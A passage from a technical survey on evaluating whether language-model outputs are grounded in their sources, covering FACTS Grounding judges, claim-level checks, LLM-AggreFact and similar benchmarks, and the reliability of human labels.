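On its own, the rule would reward vagueness. Asked for the main reasons a company's revenue fell, a model could reply that the company faced challenges that affected its revenue. That reply is grounded and useless. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* therefore describes two phases of judging:

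1. **Eligibility.** Judges check whether the response does what the user asked, using another response as a baseline. If every judge finds major issues, the response counts as inaccurate.
2. **Grounding.** Each judge decides whether the response is fully grounded.

A judge's score for a model is the percentage of the model's responses that pass, and the model's final score is the average across judges. The eligibility requirement lowered models' scores on the first leaderboard by only 0.4 to 2.9 points.

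The first version had three judges: Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Google DeepMind (2024) combined models from different companies in case a judge favoured its own family, and judges did rate their own responses about 3% higher on average. The judges also differed in strictness. Before the eligibility check, Gemini 1.5 Pro passed 88% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's responses to the public prompts, while GPT-4o passed 73%.

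#### Choosing the judges' prompts

The benchmark's developers tested seven prompts for each judge on 402 human-labelled responses. The table below shows results for six of the prompts. The first number in each cell is specificity (the percentage of ungrounded responses rejected), and the second is support recall (the percentage of grounded responses accepted). Bold marks the prompt the developers chose for each judge.

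| Judge's task | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Pro | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge the whole response at once | 27 / 93 | 5 / 96 | 6 / 99 |
| Label each sentence, then decide | **55 / 89** | 13 / 99 | 13 / 97 |
| Judge each part of the response in a separate call | 79 / 78 | 21 / 90 | 35 / 90 |
| Label each sentence and copy out an excerpt from the source | 53 / 69 | 31 / 96 | 47 / 88 |
| Do the same under stricter instructions | 66 / 65 | **44 / 95** | **68 / 83** |
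| Do the same, then recheck each sentence against its excerpt | 74 / 51 | 63 / 79 | 82 / 61 |

In the top row, where the judges made a single decision about the whole response, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o performed poorly, accepting nearly everything. GPT-4o was still right 85% of the time because most of the responses were grounded. Since accuracy can be high even when a judge accepts nearly everything, the developers chose prompts by *macro-F1* instead. For one label, F1 combines how often the judge is right when it gives that label with how many of the true cases it finds. Macro-F1 averages the F1 values for "accurate" and "inaccurate", so, like balanced accuracy, it gives both labels equal weight. The chosen prompts scored about 70 out of 100.

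Even with these prompts, the judges missed between a third and just over half of the ungrounded responses. These estimates are rough because the test set contained only fifty or sixty such responses.

#### Version 2

Version 2 came out in December 2025 as part of Google DeepMind's *FACTS Benchmark Suite* (2025). The company's *Evals* page lists the suite's grounding test as the replacement for the original. Kaggle, a data-science competition platform, holds the private half of the prompts and runs the tests.

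The 1,719 prompts are the same, but the judges are now Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, with slightly revised instructions. The developers validated them on a new set of 320 human-labelled responses. *The FACTS Leaderboard* gives precision and recall, from which one can calculate specificity, the share of ungrounded responses that a judge rejects. With the old instructions, GPT-5 accepted 93% of grounded responses but rejected only 28% of ungrounded ones. With the new instructions, it accepted 73% of grounded responses and rejected 68% of ungrounded ones, while Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 83% and rejected 49%.

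Both new judges reached a macro-F1 of about 65. On the same responses, the original three judges scored between 53 and 60 with version 1 instructions, well below their scores of about 70 in the first validation. The newer responses may have been harder to judge, or the first scores may have been too high because the developers picked the best of seven prompts using the same data on which they reported results.

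Scores from the two versions are not comparable. LLM Stats' *FACTS Grounding* page lists a self-reported 87.8% for a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro, probably from version 1. Under version 2, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 74.2%, the highest result in December 2025.

| Model | Grounding score, December 2025 |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.9 |
| GPT-5 | 69.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0 |
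| Claude 4.5 Opus | 62.1 |
| GPT-5.1 | 50.0 |
| o3 | 36.2 |

GPT-5.2 led with 76.17% on 25 March 2026, according to The Aggregate Digest's newsletter *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026). Both judges come from the companies whose models rank highest. This could be a coincidence, but version 2 has no judge from a third company for comparison.

A leading score, such as GPT-5.2's 76%, may be closer to perfect than it looks. If the judges' error rates in validation applied to the leaderboard, a model whose responses were all grounded and eligible would score only about 78%, the average of the two judges' support recall, so 76% does not mean that a quarter of GPT-5.2's responses were ungrounded. A model that never gave a grounded response would score about 42% before the eligibility check. The error rates evidently vary between models, since o3 scores below 42%.

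Other evaluators run the public FACTS Grounding prompts with their own judges. *Thomson* (2026), which describes the continual training of a large model, uses Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as judges. Results labelled "FACTS Grounding" are comparable only if the judges and their instructions match.

### Checking claim by claim

RAGAS, an open-source toolkit for evaluating systems that retrieve documents before they answer, measures groundedness with a score called "faithfulness". It works like FActScore, but checks the answer against the retrieved passages instead of Wikipedia. A language model rewrites the answer as short statements and decides whether the passages support each one. The score is the share of statements that are supported.

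The result is easier to act on than a rating from 1 to 5, because an evaluator can see which statements failed. But the score depends on how the model divides the text. In the drug-trial example, S2 contains one claim about the drug group and one about the placebo group. If only S4 fails, the explanation scores 4/5 when S2 is counted as one statement and 5/6 when it is counted as two.

*VERDI* (Qi, Dantsev and Sun, 2026) compared the two kinds of prompt at Indeed, a job-search company, using GPT-4.1-mini to judge whether generated text about a job seeker matched the person's CV. The model's decisions agreed with human labels 80.5% of the time with a single question about whether the claims were accurate, and 88.1% of the time with instructions to extract each claim, look for evidence and then combine the results.

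On another rubric, which covers details such as dates and qualifications, stricter claim-by-claim criteria reduced the judge's agreement with human labels from 95.6% to 82.1%. Qi and colleagues attribute the drop to outdated labels. This explanation is convenient, but they reviewed cases where the judge and the labels differed and confirmed that 67 labels were outdated.

### Checking the judge's quotations

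A judge that has to point to evidence can invent it. VERDI, the method that Qi and colleagues propose, looks for this in the judge's written analysis, in three steps:

1. Extract every passage that the analysis puts in quotation marks.
2. Search the source for each quotation, and accept a match if at least 80% of the words (strictly, tokens) overlap.
3. Calculate the share of quoted text that matches, with longer quotations counting for more.

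Unlike the other three designs, VERDI grades the judge. A low share suggests that the judge's decision is unreliable, whether it was "grounded" or "ungrounded".

The check takes little compute because it needs no further call to a language model, but it can pass quotations that are inaccurate or irrelevant. Suppose the judge accepts S3 and quotes the source as "No one over 65 took part". The source gives the age as 75, but five of the six words match (83%), so the misquotation passes. If the judge accepts S4, on older people and drug clearance, and quotes the sentence about enrolling 240 adults, that quotation also passes, even though it has nothing to do with clearance.

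The last prompt in the FACTS validation table covers the second gap by testing whether the excerpt that the judge chose for a sentence entails that sentence. Using both checks would establish that the quotation exists and supports the claim. However, the FACTS results suggest that this would reject many good answers, since the recheck reduced GPT-4o's support recall from 83% to 61%.

VERDI combines the quotation check with other signals from the analysis. One is the share of the judge's intermediate conclusions that agree with its final decision, on the theory that a judge that contradicts itself is more likely to be wrong. Under an all-or-nothing rule, this share can be low even when the judge is right. If a judge correctly finds that four sentences of an explanation are supported and one isn't, it must answer "no", which disagrees with four of its five intermediate conclusions. A statistical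 model weighs the signals together, which may compensate for this.

With GPT-4.1-mini as judge, the combined score separated right from wrong decisions with a ROC-AUC of 0.72 on news summaries, 0.74 on claims about Wikipedia articles and 0.91 on scientific claims. In 59% of the judge's errors on the Wikipedia claims, its analysis was largely consistent with the wrong answer. A signal taken only from the analysis can't catch these errors, but a second judge that rereads the source might, so Qi and colleagues' conclusion that no after-the-fact signal could catch them seems too strong.

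### The unit and the scorer

Entailment scores and LLM judges differ in their *unit*, the amount of text that gets a single decision, and their *scorer*, the model that makes the decision. Any unit can be used with any scorer.

| Unit | NLI classifier | Large language model |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence | SummaC | Kim and colleagues' sentence-level rubric |
| Claim | HalluScan | RAGAS |
| Whole text | The T5 model in *TRUE* | Kim and colleagues' whole-explanation rubric |

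An LLM judge that checks each claim separately performs entailment with a larger model. The FACTS prompts that require excerpts define a supported sentence as one that the context entails. Their labels "supported", "unsupported" and "contradictory" correspond to the NLI labels "entailment", "neutral" and "contradiction", and a fourth label covers sentences that need no evidence.

If a study finds that an LLM's 1-to-5 rating of a whole explanation agrees with human ratings better than SummaC does, the improvement can't be attributed to the large model alone, because the two methods differ in both the scorer and the unit of text scored. They also differ in criterion if the rating covers omissions, as it does in Kim and colleagues' rubric.

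The unit of judgment can have a large effect on its own. In the FACTS validation, the first two prompts are nearly identical, but the second adds an instruction to label each sentence before deciding. This raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's specificity from 27% to 55%. The other two judges gained only seven or eight points, and stricter instructions made a bigger difference for them. Evaluators comparing a large model with an NLI classifier as scorers should give both the same units and the same definition of support.

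A large model has advantages as a scorer because it can read the whole source at once, divide 12 by 120 to check S2, and work out which claim S5 refers to. But it also has parametric knowledge, so a judge that has learned that older people often clear drugs more slowly may accept S4 from memory, even though the source doesn't mention this. The strict FACTS instructions forbid the judge from using world knowledge unless it is trivial.

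### Rating the drug-trial explanation

The table below compares four versions of the drug-trial explanation, the original and three with S3, S4 or both removed. S3 is the deciding fact, that the trial included no one over 75, and S4 is the outside knowledge about drug clearance. The 1-to-5 ratings are invented, but they follow from a sensible reading of Kim and colleagues' rubric, assuming the judge also sees the claim. The other columns assume a careful judge that counts S2 as two claims and accepts S5.

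| Version | Whole explanation, 1 to 5 | Share of claims supported | Fully grounded? |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1 to S5 | 4 | 5/6 = 0.83 | No |
| Without S3 | 2 | 4/5 = 0.80 | No |
| Without S4 | 5 | 5/5 = 1.00 | Yes |
| Without S3 and S4 | 3 | 4/4 = 1.00 | Yes |

S3 raises the holistic rating because it states the deciding fact, which would be a crucial omission if left out. S4 lowers the rating only slightly because it is one harmless sentence in an explanation that otherwise reflects the evidence well.

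Claim-by-claim checking reverses the importance of S3 and S4. Removing S3 barely changes the share of supported claims, because S3 is only one of several. S5 still passes without it, since the judge can find the missing reason in the source. S4 is the only claim that fails, so removing it gives a perfect score and, under the all-or-nothing rule, changes the result from fail to pass.

The last row shows how a check that ignores omissions can fail. That version gives the trial's size and relapse rates, then concludes, without giving a reason, that the trial does not support the claim. A reader might reasonably think that the relapse rates point the other way. Claim-by-claim checking still gives this version full marks, and FACTS's eligibility phase would catch it only if every judge considered the missing reason a major failure to answer the request.

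The ratings in the holistic column are for a judge that uses the whole scale. GPT-4 Turbo rarely did so in Kim and colleagues' study, where its averages were 4.7 and above, and a judge like that might give all four versions a 4 or a 5.

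## How well the scores match human labels

Researchers test verifiers on claims that people have labelled as supported or unsupported. The best verifiers now agree with these labels on most claims, but agreement varies a lot with the kind of text. Two verifiers with the same balanced accuracy can also make opposite mistakes.

### LLM-AggreFact

LLM-AggreFact, the benchmark released with MiniCheck, pools 11 datasets in a shared format, where each entry has a source, a claim, and a human label for whether the source supports the claim. *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality* limits the question to whether the claim follows from the source, not whether it is true. The test set has 29,320 claims. The table uses figures from *GauntletScore*, and the table's last column gives the balanced accuracy of nimble-v4-max, the top published system on 15 November 2026.

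| Dataset | Text that the claims come from | Claims | Supported | nimble-v4-max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth | Answers based on retrieved text | 16,371 | 92% | 90.5 |
| ExpertQA | Answers to experts' questions | 3,702 | 80% | 60.4 |
| LFQA | Long answers to questions | 1,911 | 59% | 89.0 |
| REVEAL | Steps in reasoning chains | 1,710 | 23% | 89.0 |
| FactCheck-GPT | Chatbot responses | 1,566 | 24% | 80.2 |
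| ClaimVerify | AI search engines' answers | 1,088 | 73% | 75.9 |
| TofuEval-MeetingBank | Meeting summaries | 772 | 81% | 82.4 |
| TofuEval-MediaSum | Interview summaries | 726 | 76% | 73.3 |
| AggreFact-CNN | News summaries of several sentences | 558 | 90% | 67.6 |
| AggreFact-XSum | One-sentence news summaries | 558 | 51% | 78.6 |
| WiCE | Wikipedia sentences with citations | 358 | 31% | 87.1 |

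A system's overall score is the plain average of its balanced accuracies on the 11 datasets. RAGTruth has more than half the claims but counts no more than WiCE, so the small datasets have a large influence. AggreFact-CNN contains only 57 unsupported claims, and catching one more of them raises the overall score by 0.08 points.

Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B was the leader in 2024. By November 2026 the top published systems were all *decision models*, which choose from a fixed list of answers and return a probability for each without writing any text. Their output resembles an NLI classifier's, but users can also ask them other questions.

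| System | Parameters | Overall score, 15 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| nimble-v4-max | 27 billion | 79.5 |
| Clef | 27 billion | 79.0 |
| Decider v1.2 | 27 billion | 78.7 |
| Jev 1.13.0 | not given | 78.7 |
| d1-ultra | not given | 78.5 |
| nimble-v4 | 9 billion | 77.8 |

GauntletScore, which combines two decision models with a general-purpose LLM, scored 79.51 in a test by the company that sells it. Its 95% confidence interval, 78.5 to 80.5, includes the scores of the top five published systems, so the order at the top means little. GauntletScore leads nimble-v4-max by 0.06 points, less than the effect of that one extra claim in AggreFact-CNN.

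No general-purpose LLM is among the top six, but this doesn't show that LLM judges are worse. GauntletScore's developers had the LLM in their system, an unnamed frontier model, judge a sample of 2,992 claims alone. It scored 79.6, and the two decision models scored 78.7 and 77.8 on the same claims. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (do Rosario and Atef, 2026) compared Jev with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 495 claims from the benchmark's development set. Jev scored 73.3 and Astra 73.8, with a margin of error of about five points. Astra cost 187 times as much, even though 407 of its 495 answers used no reasoning at the setting the paper treated as standard. A higher setting raised its score only to 74.1, but the prompt still told it not to write out its reasoning, so an LLM judge that works through each claim might do better.

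Jev scored 73.3 in this test, more than five points below its leaderboard score. The claims and instructions were different, so scores from separate studies of "LLM-AggreFact" aren't safe to compare.

Two datasets are hard for all the leading systems. They score between 59 and 61 on ExpertQA, not far above guessing, which suggests that either the claims are very hard or the labels are unreliable. On AggreFact-CNN, where summaries are typically right except for one detail, the top six score between 64 and 68, below the small classifier FactCG-DeBERTa-L (70.1). GauntletScore reached 76.5 on AggreFact-CNN, partly by checking each summary one sentence at a time. It got 15 claims right that one of its decision models got wrong, and eight of those depended on the sentence-by-sentence checking.

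A small verifier can match human labels much better on some tasks than on others. *MuninAI* (2026) tested a MiniCheck model on 120 RAGTruth responses. Its ROC-AUC was 0.95 on question answering but only 0.71 and 0.72 on the other two tasks, summarising articles and describing businesses from structured data.

### FaithJudge

Tamber and colleagues tested their judge, FaithJudge, on FaithBench, a dataset designed to be hard. It contains 75 articles, chosen because existing detectors disagreed about their summaries, and ten summaries of each article, all from different language models. Human annotators marked unsupported or contradictory material as "unwanted", but used "benign" if it was true but absent from the article, and "questionable" if they couldn't tell.

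Tamber and colleagues scored verifiers on the clear cases, the unwanted and the fully consistent summaries. Small verifiers reached between 50% and 67% balanced accuracy. The best LLM judge without labelled examples, OpenAI's o3-mini, reached 68.8%. (A few of these verifiers had helped to select the articles, which puts them at a disadvantage.)

FaithJudge gives the judge the other nine summaries of the same article, along with the annotators' labels, the passages they marked and the parts of the source they referred to.

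| Judge | Best result without examples | With nine annotated summaries |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini (high reasoning) | 68.8 | 84.0 |
| GPT-4o | 65.9 | 79.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.6 | 77.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 64.3 | 73.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 57.9 | 71.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.9 | 60.8 |

Every judge except Llama 3.1 8B did much better with the examples. With them, o3-mini flagged 322 of the 396 summaries that contained unwanted material and accepted 176 of the 203 consistent ones.

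Some of the gain probably comes from language models making the same mistakes about the same article. If two annotated summaries give the wrong date and the summary being judged repeats it, the annotations already mark that date as wrong. The 84% therefore applies only when people have already annotated other responses to the same source. Tamber and colleagues meet this condition because they use FaithJudge for a leaderboard with a fixed set of articles, but someone checking a new document would not.

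FaithJudge's ranking of ten models also matched the human annotations more closely than the ranking from HHEM, the small classifier behind an older leaderboard from the same company. FaithJudge ordered six of the 45 pairs of models differently from the annotations, while HHEM ordered 16 differently.

### Summaries of clinical trials

Entailment scores matched human labels much less closely in a medical setting. In *Faithful by Design*, Williams (2026) had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash summarise 200 clinical trials for doctors, patients and insurers. A small NLI model scored each summary by the mean entailment probability of its sentences. One annotator rated 51 of the summaries from 1 to 3 on six dimensions, including factual accuracy, coverage of the trial's outcomes and freedom from unsupported claims.

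Williams measured agreement with Spearman's correlation, which compares two rankings and is 1 if they match and 0 if they are unrelated. Mean entailment had a correlation of 0.304 with the overall human rating, the best of three NLI metrics. With only 51 outputs, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.03 to 0.53, so the true correlation could be anywhere from almost zero to fairly strong. Mean entailment's correlation with the human ratings for unsupported claims, the dimension closest to groundedness, was –0.058. The summaries also did worst on this dimension, averaging 1.55 out of 3.

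Williams argues that an invented but plausible claim can get a high entailment score because it doesn't contradict the record. That would explain a high score from a metric that measures only contradiction, like ROSCOE's, but a correctly trained NLI model should classify such a claim as neutral and give it a low entailment probability.

The study's averages are also evidence against the explanation. Mean entailment was 0.16 for GPT-4o, 0.17 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.25 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The annotator found unsupported claims throughout the summaries, so if such claims usually scored high, these averages should have been much higher.

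It seems more likely that supported sentences scored low too. The premise was the whole trial record, and some NLI models handle long premises badly, as SummaC showed. Summaries for patients also paraphrase heavily. If nearly every sentence gets a low score, the mean can't separate good summaries from bad ones. Comparing the scores of supported and unsupported sentences would show whether this happened, but the annotator rated only whole summaries.

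Another result suggests that the NLI model performed poorly. Summaries with higher contradiction probabilities got better human ratings for balanced reporting (the confidence interval for the correlation was 0.22 to 0.66). Williams takes this as a sign that contradiction scores are sensitive to one-sided reporting, but that would produce a negative correlation on the scale as described, where 3 is the best rating.

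The study tested one small model with an unfavourable premise, so it is not a reason to reject entailment scores in general. It does weaken conclusions that rest on this particular score. Williams reports that giving the models related research papers made their summaries more faithful, based on a rise of 0.0125 in mean entailment. A change that small is hard to interpret when the score is so weakly related to human judgement.

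### Contradicted claims and missing support

LLM-AggreFact uses a single "unsupported" label for claims that the source contradicts and claims that the source doesn't mention. *When Citations Mislead?* (Demir and Canbaz, 2026) labels these separately in PARCEL, a benchmark of 3,396 claims about 85 decisions of the New York State Court of Appeals. Each claim imitates the short note that lawyers put after a citation to explain what the case decided.

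For PARCEL, a language model wrote supported claims from court decisions and then altered them. To make a "refuted" claim, it might reverse the outcome or attribute the majority's holding to a dissenting judge. To make a "not found" claim, it might add a plausible detail the decision doesn't give, such as the length of a defendant's sentence or a precedent the court never cited. Because the labels come from how the claims were made and not from human annotators, PARCEL is weaker evidence of agreement with people than the other benchmarks here.

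Seven LLM judges read each decision in full and chose among the three labels. They mislabeled 4.3% of the refuted claims and 15.4% of the "not found" claims as supported.

| Judge | Refuted claims accepted | "Not found" claims accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 3.4% | 3.7% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 2.4% | 8.3% |
| GLM-4.7 | 1.2% | 9.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9.1% | 11.7% |
| Qwen3 235B | 3.0% | 12.6% |
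| gpt-oss-120b | 6.7% | 13.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.4% | 48.8% |

Llama 3.3 70B accounts for much of the gap. Without it, the average for "not found" claims falls to about 10%. But every judge in the table did worse on missing support than on contradiction. This makes sense, since one conflicting sentence is enough to refute a claim, but a judge has to search the whole decision to establish that support is missing. Claims with an invented precedent were the hardest. The judges labelled them correctly 72% of the time on average, and Llama 3.3 70B did so only 24% of the time.

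Demir and Canbaz also read the 27 claims that at least six LLM judges got wrong. In some cases, the judges seemed to use outside legal knowledge. One claim described an appeal as being about leaving the scene of a personal injury accident. The decision never uses those words, but it cites section 600(2)(a) of the Vehicle and Traffic Law, which covers that offence. PARCEL counts the claim as "not found", though a lawyer might well call it a paraphrase, as a golf fan would in the green jacket example.

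### True statements that the source does not contain

In *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs*, Peisakhovsky, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) tested more directly whether parametric knowledge misleads judges. Their benchmark, FINAL, has 1,405 news summaries, of which 1,121 contain at least one error. Judges must describe every error in words, such as "the summary says both men were 39, but the text says one was 38". GPT-4o then matches each judge's list against the human one, and the researchers found its matches accurate when they compared them with people's.

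Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best of the four LLMs tested, with an F1 of 0.67. It found 67% of the errors, and 66% of the errors it reported were real. All four models date from 2024.

The researchers examined 150 missed errors from each model. The most common kind was a true statement that the source doesn't contain. In one example, the article says that a Japanese spacecraft landed on an asteroid but doesn't name the asteroid, and the summary correctly identifies it as Ryugu.

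To test whether GPT-4o missed these statements because they were true, the researchers replaced each true detail with a similar false one, such as the name of a different asteroid. GPT-4o then caught 88.1% of the errors. The source mentioned neither version, so a judge that only compared the summary with the source should have treated them alike. GPT-4o might have caught a few of the original statements on a second attempt, but that would hardly explain such a large change.

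S4, the sentence about older people and drug clearance, is this kind of statement. FaithJudge has the same weakness even with annotated examples to guide it. It accepted 50 of the 84 FaithBench summaries whose worst fault was "benign" material.

The judges on FINAL also raised false alarms, mostly of two kinds. They flagged details missing from the summary, although their instructions were to check only its contents. They also rejected statements that a reader could deduce from the article, so they could wrongly reject sentences like S2. *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (2026) reports a similar pattern in ratings of how well a model had interpreted people's remarks. The judge marked down inferences for going beyond what the speaker had stated, even though human raters accepted them, and gave top marks to some shallow interpretations that stayed close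 to the original wording.

The judges missed more of the faulty summaries when they were asked only whether a summary was consistent than when they were asked to list every error. Their F1 was also lower with the yes-or-no question.

### Very long sources

All of these sources fit easily into a modern model's input. Metropolitansky and Larson built two datasets with sources of more than 100,000 tokens. One has 734 claims from summaries of 22 books, and the other has 560 claims from answers to questions about a collection of 1,479 news articles.

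The models that produced these texts worked in stages, for example by summarising chapters and then summarising the summaries. Metropolitansky and Larson's method, VeriTrail, checks a claim by working backwards through these stages. An LLM picks out sentences that bear on the claim from the last set of summaries, decides whether they support it, and repeats the check on the texts those summaries were made from until it reaches the source. It stops early and rejects the claim after a set number of "not fully supported" decisions in a row.

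Each cell below gives support recall and then specificity, in percent.

| Method | Books | News |
|---|---|---|
| VeriTrail, stopping after one rejection | 83 / 87 | 76 / 90 |
| VeriTrail, stopping after three | 96 / 71 | 97 / 56 |
| GPT-4o with retrieved passages | 83 / 70 | 91 / 58 |
| Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B | 78 / 60 | 95 / 43 |
| AlignScore | 74 / 62 | 70 / 55 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro with the whole source | 90 / 31 | 45 / 70 |
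| GPT-4.1 Mini with the whole source | 99 / 18 | 94 / 29 |
| INFUSE, an NLI method that selects evidence sentences | 37 / 82 | 0.3 / 100 |

Giving an LLM the entire source worked badly. GPT-4.1 Mini labeled 82% of the unsupported claims about books as supported, and the much smaller Bespoke-MiniCheck, which processed the text in large chunks, had higher balanced accuracy on both datasets. INFUSE, by contrast, labeled almost every claim about the news as unsupported.

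VeriTrail leads partly because it uses intermediate summaries that the other methods aren't given. Those summaries often don't exist when a model explains a verdict from a single document. The long-context results come from older models. GPT-4.1 Mini is also small, and only about 80% of the news articles fit into its input. Current models may read whole books far more reliably.

### Lenient and strict verifiers

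Balanced accuracy doesn't show whether a verifier's errors are mostly false acceptances or false rejections. In 2026 studies, decision models tend to be lenient and general-purpose LLMs strict. The first three rows below come from GauntletScore's sample of LLM-AggreFact. The others come from *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2026), which tested verifiers on 2,675 whole responses from RAGTruth.

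| Verifier | Support recall | Specificity | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| First decision model in GauntletScore | 89.5 | 67.8 | 78.7 |
| Second decision model in GauntletScore | 89.0 | 66.6 | 77.8 |
| General-purpose LLM in GauntletScore | 79.7 | 79.5 | 79.6 |
| Decider | 96.8 | 68.5 | 82.7 |
| Jev | 85.6 | 79.4 | 82.5 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 71.2 | 94.1 | 82.7 |

Decider and GPT-6 Sol have the same balanced accuracy, but Decider misses nearly a third of the faulty responses and GPT-6 Sol rejects more than a quarter of the good ones. Do Rosario and Atef found the same pattern, with Jev accepting 23% of unsupported claims and GPT-6 Astra accepting 14%. Someone screening drug information before publication would probably want GPT-6 Sol. If every flag takes an expert an hour to review, Decider might be the better choice.

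These profiles can change with how much text is scored at once. Clef scores 87.3 on RAGTruth's individual claims in LLM-AggreFact but 68.2 on Liu and colleagues' whole responses.

It is less clear how the two families differ on particular kinds of error. All the evidence that judges overlook missing support and accept true outside facts comes from tests of LLMs. A small NLI model contains less world knowledge, so it might be better at rejecting S4, but none of these benchmarks compares the two families on such statements.

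LLM judges also seem to have become strict only recently. The judges that accepted nearly everything, such as GPT-4o with the simplest FACTS prompt and GPT-4.1 Mini with whole books, are from 2024 and early 2025. In PARCEL, Gemini 3 Flash wrongly accepted 3.5% of the refuted and "not found" claims combined, compared with 10% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Gemini 3 Flash apparently also wrote the claims, which may have helped it. *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026) compared newer judges with two annotators. Gemini 3 Flash missed none of the 46 claims that one annotator called unsupported, and GPT-5.2 missed one. But GPT-5.2 also flagged 12 claims that the other annotator accepted, many of them borderline overstatements.

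*EJAI* (2026), a study of an AI tool for debating the environmental effects of data centres, provides the cleanest comparison between generations of judge model because both judges rated the same 185 claims. GPT-4o rated 3.8% of them as unsupported, and GPT-6 Astra 13.5%. The figure for human raters was 9.5%.

A judge that accepted every claim would have agreed with about 90.5% of the human labels. GPT-4o, the older model, agreed with 90.0% and Astra with 85.1%, so GPT-4o's higher score is no evidence that it can recognise an unsupported claim.

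## How reliable the human labels are

Agreement with human labels measures a verifier's accuracy only if the labels are right. But annotators overlook errors and don't always apply the rule a benchmark relies on.

### Summaries that are mostly right

Many summarisation benchmarks give each summary one human label and count it as faithful only if the source supports every sentence. In *Averaging Bias*, Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) tested whether annotators follow this rule or accept summaries that are mostly right.

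Five open-weight LLM judges labelled each sentence 1 (supported) or 0. The researchers combined these labels by taking either the minimum, which implements the strict rule, or the mean, and measured how well each result correlated with the human label. If annotators followed the strict rule and the judges made no mistakes, the minimum would match the human labels perfectly and the mean would do worse.

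| Benchmark | Judges for which the mean did better | Correlation for the largest judge, minimum / mean | Flagged sentences confirmed as unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN | 3 of 5 | 0.39 / 0.41 | 10 of 13 |
| AggreFact-Other | 5 of 5 | 0.19 / 0.24 | 22 of 28 |
| DiverSumm | 3 of 5 | 0.40 / 0.41 | 5 of 10 |
| HaluEval | 5 of 5 | 0.39 / 0.47 | 24 of 27 |

For the last column, Zhang and colleagues manually reviewed up to 25 summaries per benchmark that had a "faithful" label but in which all five judges had flagged a sentence. In one confirmed case, the summary said that Barcelona were six points clear, but the source said the manager was six games from winning the title. Other confirmed cases are less serious, such as a summary that included a link to more Manchester United news.

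Labels like these can put the wrong verifier at the top of a ranking. In a hypothetical benchmark of 100 summaries, 40 are fully supported, 30 have one bad sentence and 30 are mostly wrong. Annotators accept the 40 good summaries and 20 of those with one bad sentence, and reject the rest. A verifier that perfectly applies the strict rule agrees with 80 of their labels. A lenient verifier that accepts anything mostly right passes all 30 summaries with one bad sentence and agrees with 90 labels. The lenient verifier ranks higher, although by the benchmark's own definition it is wrong about 30 summaries and the strict one about none. This may partly explain why SummaC did worse when its developers replaced the mean with the minimum.

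### Are the annotators really averaging?

The study relies on LLM judges to find errors in the human labels, but the judges also make errors. False alarms distort the minimum more than the mean, so unreliable judges could make the mean look better even if the annotators were strict.

Zhang and colleagues calculated the maximum error rate a judge could have before the comparison stopped being informative. They also labelled 492 sentences themselves to estimate the judges' error rates, which ranged from 10% to 29%. Every estimate is below its limit, but some of the confidence intervals extend above it, contrary to what the paper says. On AggreFact-CNN, the paper's own figures put the limit at 17.5% and the upper ends of all the judges' intervals between 22% and 26%. The calculation also assumes that false alarms and missed errors are equally likely, although the judges were prompted to reject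 a sentence when in doubt.

The two benchmarks with the clearest results have further problems. In HaluEval, nobody rated the summaries. Its developers counted the reference summaries that came with news articles as faithful and had ChatGPT write unfaithful versions. The 24 confirmed sentences therefore show that the reference summaries contain unsupported material, but they don't show how annotators make decisions.

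AggreFact-Other consists mostly of answers to questions, and the software that split them into sentences often produced fragments. In the sample the researchers hand-labelled, 54% of the pieces were too incomplete to judge, which left 28 usable sentences in 25 texts. The minimum and the mean are identical for a text with one sentence, so much of the difference between them on this benchmark probably comes from how the judges handled fragments. The result also depends on the statistic, because the minimum did better for four of the five judges when the researchers used the judges' probabilities instead of yes-or-no labels and compared rankings.

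On the remaining two datasets, AggreFact-CNN and DiverSumm, the mean did better for only three of the five judges. In the paper's simulation, the mean would lead by only 0.03 even if annotators averaged on 60% of AggreFact-CNN's summaries, so a small gap doesn't rule out averaging. But these results would also fit no averaging at all, so they are weak evidence either way.

A follow-up test avoids some of these problems. It uses about 10,000 summary sentences that people had labelled individually, and splits each into about five short claims. In all ten comparisons, the mean of the claim labels matched the human label better than the minimum did. Judges unanimously flagged a claim in 14% of the sentences that people had accepted in the TofuEval dataset, and in 10% of those in the other dataset. The researchers reread ten of these flagged sentences from each dataset and confirmed errors in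 four from TofuEval and five from the other. One described a resolution as passing with "unanimous support", but the source recorded only that "the ayes have it". If those small samples are typical, roughly one accepted sentence in twenty contains an unsupported claim.

The manual reviews are more convincing than the correlations. They show that human labels miss errors, but not that annotators average correctness over a whole summary. For many AggreFact-CNN summaries, annotators marked individual errors, and the benchmark's developers rejected any summary with at least one mark. An annotator who followed that procedure and accepted a faulty summary had overlooked the error. The cause hardly matters for how verifiers rank, because a lenient verifier benefits whenever annotators accept mostly correct text.

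Unreliable labels are probably at least part of the reason the leading verifiers score only about 60% on ExpertQA, which supplies more than half of AggreFact-Other. All five judges flagged a sentence in 40% of the texts that AggreFact-Other labels as faithful, and most of the flagged sentences that the researchers checked were unsupported.

### Partial support

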